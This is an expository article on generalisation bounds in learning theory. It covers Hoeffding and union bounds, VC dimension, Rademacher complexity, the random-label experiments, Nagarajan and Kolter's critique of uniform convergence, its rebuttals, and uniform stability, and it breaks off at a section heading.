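# Uniform-convergence and algorithm-dependent generalisation bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds that move between them

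## Why training error misleads, and what a generalisation bound states

A generalisation bound is a guarantee about how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data. Such guarantees belong to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works. They are needed because the training procedure picks a model for scoring well on the training examples, which makes its error on those examples a biased estimate of its error on new data.

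Theorists prove these guarantees in two main ways. A uniform-convergence bound holds simultaneously for every model the learner could have produced, while an algorithm-dependent bound holds only for the model that a given learning algorithm does produce. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, apply to a probability distribution over models and share features with both. In *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024) derived bounds of either kind from a single PAC-Bayes theorem by changing a user-chosen function. This may be a real passage from one kind to the other or only a repackaging of existing bounds, and deciding which requires care about what each kind guarantees and for which models.

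### Risk, sample and gap

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples, each an input with its correct label, and outputs a rule for labelling new inputs. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a weather example in which the input is air pressure and cloud cover, and the label is rain or no rain. The learner's rule is called a hypothesis, h, and the hypothesis class H is the set of all hypotheses the learner could output, for instance every setting of the weights in a neural network of fixed architecture. The sample S consists of m training examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D. Nobody can verify this independence, and Langford concedes that even weather observations from well-separated days are only approximately independent.

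A loss function ℓ(h, z) scores the hypothesis h on the example z. Losses here lie between 0 and 1. The most common choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages of the loss matter:

- the true risk R(h), the average of ℓ(h, z) over new examples z from D;
- the empirical risk R_S(h) = (1/m) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, z_m)], the average over the sample.

With the 0–1 loss, R(h) is the error rate on new data and R_S(h) is the training error. The learner can compute R_S(h) but not R(h), because D is unknown. The difference, R(h) − R_S(h), is the generalisation gap. Some papers work with its absolute value, its square, or the binary kl defined below. A small gap does not guarantee a good model, since a rule that guesses at random has a gap near zero and is wrong half the time. But many learners pick the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk, which makes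 sense only if the gap is small for that hypothesis.

A typical bound has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + (a term that shrinks as m grows and rises with some measure of complexity).

The confidence parameter δ, often 0.05 or 0.01, is an upper limit on the probability, over the random draw of the sample S, that the bound fails. If many teams each drew their own S and computed the bound, on average at most a fraction δ of them would get a false bound. δ does not tell a team how probable it is that its own trained model is good. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces the abbreviation PAC, "probably approximately correct", to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It means that, with high probability, the risk is approximately equal to the correct value, which was zero in Valiant's original setting.

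### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose that someone fixes h before seeing any data. The m losses on the sample are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is R(h), and R_S(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far such an average can stray:

P[ R(h) − R_S(h) > ε ] ≤ exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a first generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

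R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) is about 0.012. So if a rule errs on 8% of the sample, the bound puts its true error at no more than about 9.2%. The bound fails for at most 5% of samples. Halving the term takes four times as much data. Changing δ has much less effect because δ enters only through a logarithm, so cutting it a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the term from 0.012 to just under 0.020.

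The proof in Alquier's tutorial is short, and PAC-Bayes proofs reuse parts of it. For any t > 0, the gap exceeds ε exactly when exp(tm · gap) exceeds exp(tmε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity seldom exceeds a large multiple of its mean, so the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most the mean of exp(tm · gap) divided by exp(tmε). The examples are independent, so this mean is a product of m factors, each at most exp(t²/8) because the losses lie between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(mt²/8 − tmε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²).

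The proof needs h to be fixed at the step that splits the expectation into factors. If h depends on S, the loss on z₁ depends on the other examples through h, and the expectation of the product no longer splits. R(h) is also no longer the expected value of the training losses.

### Choosing after seeing the data

Suppose 1,000 classifiers assign one of two labels by independent coin flips, so that each has a true error of 0.5. A learner scores them all on the same 100 points and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. A typical classifier makes about 50 mistakes, with a standard deviation of 5. Palatucci and Carlson (2008), in *On the Chance Accuracies of Large Collections of Classifiers*, derived an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes made by the best classifier. For M classifiers scored on m points, it is the sum of P(X > i)^M for i from 0 to m − 1, where X is the number of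 mistakes a single classifier makes. For M = 1,000 and m = 100, the sum is about 33.9, a training error of 0.34, but the chosen classifier is still wrong half the time on new data. In the paper's own example, 200 people bet on 20 football games by tossing coins, and the expected accuracy of the best of them is 80%.

For m = 100 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound allows a gap of 0.122, but the classifier with the lowest training error has an expected gap of 0.16. The bound is quite safe for any one of these classifiers named in advance, because it fails only if that classifier makes 37 mistakes or fewer, which happens with probability 0.006. But among 1,000 independent classifiers, about six will do that on an average sample, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest training error, so the bound fails for its choice almost every time, despite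 a nominal failure rate of 5%. More data does not fix this, because the bound and the gap shrink at the same rate. At m = 10,000 the bound allows 0.012, while the best of the 1,000 has a training error near 0.484 and hence a gap of 0.016.

In symbols the mistake is one of word order, and Langford's theorems keep the two orders apart. Hoeffding's inequality gives

for every h in H: P[ R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

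whereas a learner that is free to choose needs

P[ for every h in H: R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In the first line, each hypothesis has its own collection of bad samples, of probability at most δ, and a thousand such collections can together cover nearly every sample. In the second line, there is a single collection of bad samples for the whole class. Besides the size of H, the overlap between the hypotheses' bad samples also matters. As Langford points out, if all the classifiers were the same, their bad samples would coincide and the bound for a single classifier would be the right one.

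One solution is to test the chosen hypothesis on fresh examples. Because the learner never saw them, h is fixed relative to this test set, and the single-hypothesis bound applies again. Langford recommends this as standard practice for reporting results. However, the test examples can't be used for training, and Langford notes that for some combinations of learner and problem, training on them would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0. The guarantee also stops holding once engineers adjust a model in response to its test score, as happens with competition leaderboards, because the model then depends on the test set too. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) addresses this by giving analysts access to the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single example.

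Theorists can get a guarantee from the training sample itself in two ways. One is to prove the second line above for every hypothesis in the class at once, which covers any choice the learner might make. The resulting bound loosens as the class grows richer, whether one counts hypotheses and adds up their failure probabilities (the union bound) or measures an infinite class by its VC dimension. The other is to study how the learner chooses. Hoeffding's bound still holds if the learner ignores the data, and a somewhat weaker guarantee holds if the learner is stable, meaning that its output hardly changes when one example changes. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) finds the first approach appealing because it applies to any data and any learner. It suggests that this requirement may be too strict for deep neural networks, where some hypotheses in the class generalise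 badly but those that common algorithms find on natural data generalise well.

### Distributions over hypotheses, and two divergences

A probability distribution over H gives each hypothesis a weight, so it is intermediate between a single hypothesis and the entire class. PAC-Bayes theory uses two such distributions, a prior π that is fixed before S is seen and a posterior ρ that may depend on S. A learner can use ρ by drawing a hypothesis from it at random or by taking a weighted vote of all hypotheses. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but neither distribution has to come from Bayes' rule.

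The usual measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(ρ‖π) = the average, over h drawn from ρ, of ln( ρ(h) / π(h) ).

If the prior gives each of the 1,000 coin-flippers probability 1/1,000, a posterior that puts all its probability on the winner has KL divergence ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Spreading the probability evenly over the ten best lowers it to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and leaving the prior unchanged gives 0. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. KL(ρ‖π) is infinite whenever ρ gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under π. The KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change it. In the first case, KL(π‖ρ) is infinite because the posterior gives probability zero to 999 classifiers that have positive probability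 under the prior. KL(ρ‖π) is also infinite if π is a bell curve over the weights of a neural network and ρ puts all its probability on one exact weight vector, because a bell curve gives any single point probability zero. This case comes up often because ordinary training outputs one exact weight vector.

The binary kl, in lower case, is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

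kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Here q is usually the empirical risk and p the true risk. It treats equal gaps unequally. For a training error of 0.4 and a true error of 0.5 it is 0.020; for 0 and 0.1, also a gap of 0.1, it is 0.105. This matches how error counts behave, since chance alone moves a rate near one half much more easily than a rate near zero. For a hypothesis fixed in advance whose true risk exceeds its empirical risk, Langford shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

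kl( R_S(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

Because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², this bound implies the square-root bound above and can be far tighter. With no errors on 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it limits the true error to 0.0003, while the square-root bound gives 0.012.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what one knows without data, such as that the error rate is at most 1. Many bounds have the same form as Hoeffding's, with a complexity term C in place of ln(1/δ). The term √(C/2m) then reaches 1 when C is twice the number of examples m, so with 10,000 examples the bound is vacuous at a complexity of 20,000. The binary-kl form stays below 1 at any C, but with no training errors and the same C and m it still gives 0.86, which is worse than the error rate of 0.5 from guessing at random between two equally common labels.

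### What the right-hand side may depend on

Nearly every bound contains m and δ. Bounds differ in what else enters, and there are five candidates.

- The hypothesis class H. The VC dimension is a number of this sort, the same for every sample and every learner.
- The data distribution D. Such a term can reflect that real data are easier than the worst case, but nobody can compute it exactly without knowing D.
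- The learning algorithm, through its stability for example. Two learners that search the same class can then get different bounds.
- The sample S. The Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs on the given examples, depends on S and H together.
- The output h, or the posterior ρ. The bound can then be small for a simple hypothesis and large for a complicated one.

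A single complexity term may combine several of these. Viallard and colleagues stress that the term they start from, ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) for one hypothesis drawn from the posterior, depends only on that hypothesis and the sample, whereas the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity depend on the whole class. They suggest that such a term might track the actual gap more closely.

Which hypotheses a bound holds for is a separate question from what its complexity term depends on. Langford's "Occam's razor" bound is uniform, since it holds for all hypotheses at once, but its complexity term, ln(1/π(h)), varies with the hypothesis. Conversely, a VC bound can be applied to the output of a single algorithm even though its complexity term does not depend on the algorithm.

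## Uniform convergence: one bound for every hypothesis

A uniform-convergence bound limits the worst gap anywhere in the hypothesis class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define it as the smallest ε for which

P[ sup over h in H of |R(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The supremum, sup, is the largest value of the gap over the class, or the value the gap approaches if there is no largest one. The absolute value makes the bound two-sided, so the true risk can be neither far above nor far below the empirical risk. Someone concerned only about overfitting needs just the one-sided version, without the absolute value. Part of the dispute over deep learning depends on this distinction.

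The supremum is a worst case over hypotheses for one distribution D. A distribution-free bound also takes the worst case over distributions, because the same ε has to work for every D. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses both in its definition. Uniform convergence holds for a learning problem if the expected supremum of the gap, at the worst D, goes to zero as m grows.

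For the same class H, the supremum of the gap between sample loss and expected loss can be 0 or 1, depending on the data distribution D. Let H contain every function from the real line to two labels. If D always produces the same example, each hypothesis has the same loss on the sample as on new data, so the supremum is 0. If D spreads its inputs continuously over the line, some function in H is right on the m training points and wrong everywhere else, so the supremum is 1 for any m.

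### Adding up the failures of a finite class

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are enough. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If H has M hypotheses, each has a gap above ε on a fraction of samples no larger than exp(−2mε²), so the chance that any of them does is at most M·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all h in H at once,

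R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The two-sided version has 2M in place of M. For the 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers scored on 100 points, the square-root term is 0.22 at δ = 0.05, which exceeds the winner's expected gap of 0.16. Because M enters through a logarithm, a million classifiers would raise the term only to 0.29.

A neural network stored on a computer also belongs to a finite class. With p weights of 32 bits each there are 2^(32p) settings, so ln M is about 22p. For 1.65 million weights and 50,000 examples, the square root is about 19, so the bound is vacuous. The bound is also looser than necessary because M counts two settings of the weights separately even when they compute the same function.

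### VC dimension

Many infinite classes behave like small finite ones on any given sample. For example, the rules "predict 1 if x exceeds t", one for each real number t, produce only m + 1 different labellings of m distinct points. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that one can count labellings instead of hypotheses. Two rules that agree on the sample may still have different true risks, so their proof replaces the true risk with the error on an imaginary second sample of m examples, called the ghost sample. Then only the labellings of the combined 2m points matter, and the union bound applies again.

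The VC dimension summarises how fast the number of labellings grows. A class shatters a set of k points if its hypotheses produce all 2^k labellings of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for the threshold rules, because no threshold labels a point 1 and a larger point 0. It is 3 for straight lines in the plane. The dimension need not match the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall Vapnik's example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

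By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m points when m is at least d. For d = 10 and m = 10,000, this bound is about 2 × 10³⁴, compared with roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings.

### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension ignores the data entirely. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise on the inputs actually at hand. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and draw a random sign σᵢ for each training input xᵢ by tossing a fair coin. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

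the average, over the random signs, of sup over h in H of (1/m) · [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σ_m h(x_m)].

A single hypothesis scores 0, since its predictions agree with random signs half the time on average. A class that shatters the sample scores 1. The 1,000 coin-flippers score about 0.32 on 100 points, because the best of them disagrees with a random labelling on about 34 points. Averaging the empirical complexity over samples from D gives the Rademacher complexity Rad_m(H), and with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

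R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Rad_m(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The proof first bounds how far the largest gap in the class rises above its mean. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most 1/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, the gap exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2m) on all but a fraction δ of samples. The second step bounds the mean using the ghost sample. Swapping a training example with its ghost counterpart leaves the distribution unchanged, so we can put a random sign in front of each difference, which gives a bound in terms of the Rademacher complexity. This step can lose a factor of two, as it does for the coin-flippers, whose expected largest gap is 0.16 and whose complexity is 0.32.

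Massart's lemma connects this to counting. A class that produces N labellings of the sample has empirical Rademacher complexity of at most √(2 ln N / m). Putting in Sauer's limit on N gives the VC bound:

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( 2d ln(em/d) / m ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(em/d) is about 7.91. The complexity term is then √0.0158, or 0.126, and the confidence term is 0.012, for a total of 0.138. A rule with 8% training error is therefore guaranteed to have a true error of at most 21.8%, compared with 9.2% for a rule fixed in advance. The looser guarantee covers every hypothesis in the class and every distribution.

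The guarantee disappears as d approaches m. The complexity term reaches 1 when d is about 19% of m, and √2 when d = m. Beyond that point Sauer's lemma no longer limits the number of labellings, so the class may produce all 2^m of them, and Massart's lemma gives √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 however large m is. A better distribution-free proof would not fix this. Suppose D is uniform over d points that the class shatters. The sample contains at most m of them, and some hypothesis is right on all of those and wrong on all the rest, so its gap is at least 1 − m/d, which is 0.9 when d = 10m.

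Rademacher complexity can be small even when the VC dimension is huge. For linear classifiers whose weight vector w has limited length, it leads to a bound of order ‖w‖/(γ√m), where γ is the margin, or how far the output is on the correct side of zero for the training examples. This bound does not include the number of input dimensions. Many bounds for neural networks likewise use the norms of the weights instead of the number of weights.

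### When learning requires uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a problem learnable if some learning rule's expected true risk approaches the lowest in the class at a rate that holds for every distribution. They report that binary classification problems are learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and hence exactly when uniform convergence holds.

A finite VC dimension is necessary. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size m the class H shatters some set of 2m points. Let D be uniform on those points and label each by a coin toss. Some hypothesis in H has zero error, whatever the tosses. The learner sees at most half the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected error is at least 1/4. This holds for every m, so no learning rule has a rate that works for all distributions.

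That adversary picks the distribution to suit the sample size. Someone who trains one algorithm on one kind of data faces no such adversary, and a learner can then generalise without uniform convergence. One example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that uniform convergence cannot work for this rule, because its possible outputs form a class of unbounded complexity, yet researchers had used its stability to bound its error since the 1970s.

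Outside classification and regression, even distribution-free learning can be possible without uniform convergence. In stochastic convex optimisation, the hypothesis is a vector w from a bounded convex set, and the loss is a convex function of w that changes at a limited rate. Suppose w has length at most 1, each example includes each coordinate independently with probability 1/2, and the loss is the length of the part of w on the included coordinates. With 2^m coordinates, there is at least a 63% chance that some coordinate appears in none of the m examples. The unit vector along that coordinate then has a training loss of 0 and a true loss of 1/2. So the supremum of the gap does not shrink as m grows if the dimension can grow too.

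The problem is nevertheless learnable in any dimension. A learner that minimises the training loss plus a small multiple of ‖w‖² comes within order 1/√m of the best true loss on every problem of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that empirical risk minimisation, the rule of picking a hypothesis with the lowest training loss, fails on some learnable problems. It succeeds on others even though uniform convergence fails. They also found that a problem in this wider setting is learnable exactly when there is a suitably stable learning rule whose training loss approaches the minimum.

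Their example with a single, overfitting minimiser needed a dimension exponential in the sample size m. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the dimension to 6m, which settled an open question from Vitaly Feldman. In their problem, with probability at least 1/2, every w whose training loss is within about m^(−3/2) of the minimum has a true loss worse than the best by a constant. The regularised learner still succeeds, so its success must come from how it chooses a solution rather than from any general tendency of well-fitting solutions to generalise.

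### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks are classifiers, so distribution-free learning with a whole network class does require a finite VC dimension well below m. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how far practice is from that. They trained standard image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, once on the true labels and once on labels drawn at random, with the same architecture and training settings. The data were CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies without weight decay, data augmentation or other explicit regularisation:

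| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

When the team corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, including the corrupted ones. Test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, towards the 90% expected from random guessing.

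For the small Inception network, the generalisation gap is 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. Both runs use the same class, training inputs and sample size, so a complexity term that depends only on these has the same value in both. It must be at least 0.90 to be valid for the random labels, which makes it useless for the true ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the empirical Rademacher complexity of such networks to be close to 1. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + n weights can produce any labelling of m given points in n dimensions. For CIFAR10, cropped as in their experiments, that is about 102,000 weights, fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

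The experiment does not rule out bounds whose complexity term depends on the labels or on the trained weights. Nor does it show that SGD uses the whole class when the labels are real, because the networks it reaches from real labels may differ from those it reaches from random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that SGD cannot be confined to a small, simple part of the class, since it could not then have fitted the random labels. But this does not exclude such confinement when the labels are real. One could therefore discard every network that SGD is unlikely to output on the real distribution and apply uniform convergence to the rest. Many authors used some version of this approach after 2016, usually by restricting the norms of the weights.

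### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Nagarajan and Kolter first examined the norm-based bounds from this work. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example until the networks classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two prominent bounds that contain such norms grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this evidence concerns particular bounds in particular settings. To test whether uniform convergence itself was at fault, they looked for the best bound it could ever give.

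Their tightest algorithm-dependent version starts with a collection of samples that has total probability at least 1 − δ, and keeps only the hypotheses that the learner outputs on those samples. It then takes the largest |R(h) − R_S(h)| over every kept hypothesis h and every sample S in the collection, including samples on which the learner did not train h. The bound, ε_unif-alg, is the smallest such value over all choices of collection. Discarding more hypotheses would leave some of the learner's likely outputs without a guarantee.

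The learning problem on which this bound fails is linear. Each input has a signal part x₁ with few coordinates and a noise part x₂ with N coordinates, where N is much larger than m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2y·u, for a fixed vector u of length 1/√m, and the noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/N. The learner starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example. Its final signal weights are 2m·u, and its final noise weights are the sum of yᵢx₂ᵢ over the training examples.

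Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive number means a correct answer.

- On a new example the signal contributes 4, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/N). With N = 1,000m the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier errs on only about 4 in 100,000 new examples.
- On a training example the signal again contributes 4, but the noise weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is near 36, and the training error is zero.
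- On a training example with its noise part negated, x₂ replaced by −x₂, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets nearly all such examples wrong, and for large enough N it gets all of them wrong.

Let S′ be the sample S with all its noise parts negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as probable a sample as S. Whichever collection of samples is chosen, S falls outside it with probability at most δ, and so does S′. So with probability close to 1 − 2δ or more, both samples are in the collection, and the classifier trained on S has true risk below ε but misclassifies all of S′. The definition of ε_unif-alg includes the gap between this classifier's true risk and its error on S′, which is at least 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for δ up to 1/4 and N large enough (of order m·ln(m/δ) and m·ln(1/ε)), the learner's own generalisation gap is at most ε while ε_unif-alg is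 at least 1 − ε. Letting the bound vary with the hypothesis does not help, since it is still nearly vacuous for most of the hypotheses that the learner outputs.

As with the 1,000 coin-flippers, each classifier has its own bad samples, and together these make up far more than a fraction δ of all samples. But here, every classifier the learner actually chooses is good.

They found the same effect in a trained network. The task was to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units by SGD, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m as the number of training points m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new set has the same distribution as a fresh sample, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that SGD on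 large networks finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with many small distortions around the training points.

The linear result depends on the absolute value in the definition. The classifier does much worse on S′ than on new data, which is the harmless direction. All the hypotheses have a true risk of at most ε, so R(h) − R_S(h) cannot exceed ε, and a one-sided bound over the same set would be tiny. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they reply that existing proof techniques control both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. This seems right as a statement about proofs, since deriving the tiny one-sided bound here requires already knowing that every hypothesis in the set has low true risk, which the bound was supposed to establish.

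Nagarajan and Kolter extend the conclusion to PAC-Bayes bounds, although these are usually one-sided. The standard PAC-Bayes inequality bounds the average risk of a posterior. To cover a single trained network, researchers had centred a posterior on it and either added terms for the change in loss when the weights are perturbed, or used a margin large enough to absorb the change. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that both types of bound fail too. In the linear example, the perturbation type gives a bound of at least e^(−3/2)(1 − ε) − (1 − e^(−3/2))ε, which is about 0.22 when ε is small. A guarantee of 0.22 is poor for a classifier with almost no error, but it is well below the 1 − ε they prove for uniform convergence, and their description of it as "nearly vacuous" is too strong. The theorem also does not apply to the PAC-Bayes guarantee for the posterior's average risk. They suspect, but do not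 prove, that any other way of deriving a bound for a single network from PAC-Bayes would also fail.

### Replies that keep uniform convergence

Some researchers took the result as a reason to abandon uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) cites the result when it turns to algorithmic stability. Others still used uniform convergence but applied it to a different set of hypotheses.

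Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply it to a stand-in for the learned hypothesis. For any surrogate Q, which may be a single hypothesis or a distribution over them, the expected gap of the learned hypothesis ĥ splits exactly into three expected differences:

[R(ĥ) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R_S(Q)] + [R_S(Q) − R_S(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence over the possible surrogates bounds the middle difference, and the other differences need other arguments. A good surrogate has nearly the same true risk as ĥ but depends less on the sample, though its training error is usually higher.

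Negrea and colleagues give a simple example of the bad sample S′. Inputs are strings of bits, and the label is whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training input, and only when the flipped string is not also in the training set. Its true risk is tiny. But the set of flipped strings is as probable as the training sample, and the classifier almost always gets all of it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails. As a surrogate, Negrea and colleagues redraw the first k bits of every training input at random and average over the results. Their bound on the expected gap then falls rapidly as k grows. For 10,000 training strings of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits per string gives a bound of about 0.14, and redrawing 30 gives about 0.0001.

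Changing k moves the argument gradually between two extremes, which Negrea and colleagues call tautological. If the surrogate retains all the information in the sample, it is the learned hypothesis, and the decomposition only restates the gap to be bounded. If it retains none, it is the learner's average output over all possible samples, uniform convergence over this one surrogate is trivial, and the difference in training error contains the whole gap. Only the choices in between can give a useful bound. They do so here, although the true risk was already easy to calculate directly. The method needs a surrogate suited to the problem, and Negrea and colleagues supply one for this example and one for linear regression, but none for a trained deep network.

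*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the learned predictor itself and restricts the comparison to interpolators, which are predictors with zero training error. Lijia Zhou and other researchers had proposed this restriction in 2020, and theorists had long used it for noiseless problems. The restriction removes the troublesome pairing in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because a classifier that misclassifies S′ does not interpolate S′. The set of hypotheses now depends on the sample, as in other researchers' bounds over data-dependent hypothesis sets.

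Koehler and colleagues prove their result for linear regression with squared loss, Gaussian inputs and at least as many dimensions as examples. With high probability, every weight vector w of length at most B that fits the training data exactly has

true risk ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · T / m,

where T is the mean squared length of an input and γ shrinks as m grows. The limit B has to be at least the length of the true weight vector w*. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, which is also the lowest possible true risk. If the inputs spread over enough directions, the shortest interpolator has a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(m/T). Putting this in for B gives a true risk of about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/m))², and this tends to σ² when ‖w*‖²T is small compared with m. A spare constant factor in front of B²T/m would have spoiled the result, and earlier bounds for general data had a large one.

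Bounds on the gap can be informative even for interpolators of noisy data, though Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that they must be vacuous. They point out, correctly, that if even the best classifier has error q, an interpolator has a gap of at least q, however large the sample. But a bound that converges to the noise level still shows that no predictor could do much better than the interpolator. Koehler and colleagues obtain such a bound in the regression problem. It covers every interpolator with sufficiently small norm, not only the one with the smallest, which supports the view that small norm is what matters there. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs. They see no reason why the result should fail for other data, but leave that case open.

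## Algorithm-dependent bounds: one bound for the learner's output

Someone who trains a single algorithm needs a guarantee only for the hypothesis that comes out of it. Write A(S) for the output of algorithm A on the sample S. An algorithm-dependent bound is a number ε such that

P[ R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

If A makes random choices, the probability is also over those choices. The bound has no supremum over the class H. The gap of A(S) is at most the largest gap in H, so the smallest valid ε is no larger than it is for a one-sided uniform bound.

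How much smaller an algorithm-dependent bound is than a uniform bound depends on the learner. In the earlier example, 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers are scored on 100 points, with δ = 0.05. If the learner always outputs the first classifier, the smallest valid ε is 0.08. If it outputs the classifier with the best score, the smallest valid ε is 0.19. The smallest one-sided uniform bound is also 0.19, because every classifier has a true error of 0.5, so the one with the best score has the largest gap. In any class, a uniform bound is the algorithm-dependent bound for the worst possible learner, which always picks the hypothesis with the largest gap.

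Dependence on the algorithm is separate from dependence on the data. Uniform stability gives a single ε for all samples and all data distributions. Mutual-information bounds also have the same value for every sample, but that value changes with the distribution D. A margin bound varies with the sample and depends on the algorithm only through its output, so two algorithms that output the same network on the same sample get the same bound.

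### Uniform stability

In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff bounded the gap using a single number that measures an algorithm's sensitivity to its training data. An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if removing any one example from any sample changes its loss at any test point by at most β:

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S without zᵢ), z)| ≤ β for all S, i and z.

Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

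This bounds the expected gap. Let z′ be a fresh example, and let Sⁱ be the sample with zᵢ replaced by z′. The loss of A(S) on zᵢ has the same expected value as the loss of A(Sⁱ) on z′, because the two differ only in which example is called zᵢ and which is called z′. The expected gap is therefore the average over i of the expected value of ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′), which is at most 2β.

It remains to limit how far the gap strays from its average. Replacing one training example changes the true risk by at most 2β. It changes the empirical risk by at most 2β + 1/m, where 1/m allows for the loss on the replaced example itself. The gap thus moves by at most 4β + 1/m, and McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

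R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + 2β + (4mβ + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

No property of the hypothesis class appears on the right-hand side. For m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/m, the added terms come to 0.061, about five times the 0.012 for a hypothesis fixed in advance. For β = 1/√m they come to 4.9, which makes the bound vacuous. More data does not help in the second case, because the factor m in 4mβ grows as fast as the other factors shrink.

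Stability of order 1/√m is common. For the regularised learner in stochastic convex optimisation, with penalty λ‖w‖², β is of order 1/(λm). The best rate requires λ to shrink like 1/√m, so β is about 1/√m. For iterative methods such as SGD, stability can also worsen as the number of steps grows (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026, *Algorithmic Stability I*).

### Removing the factor √m

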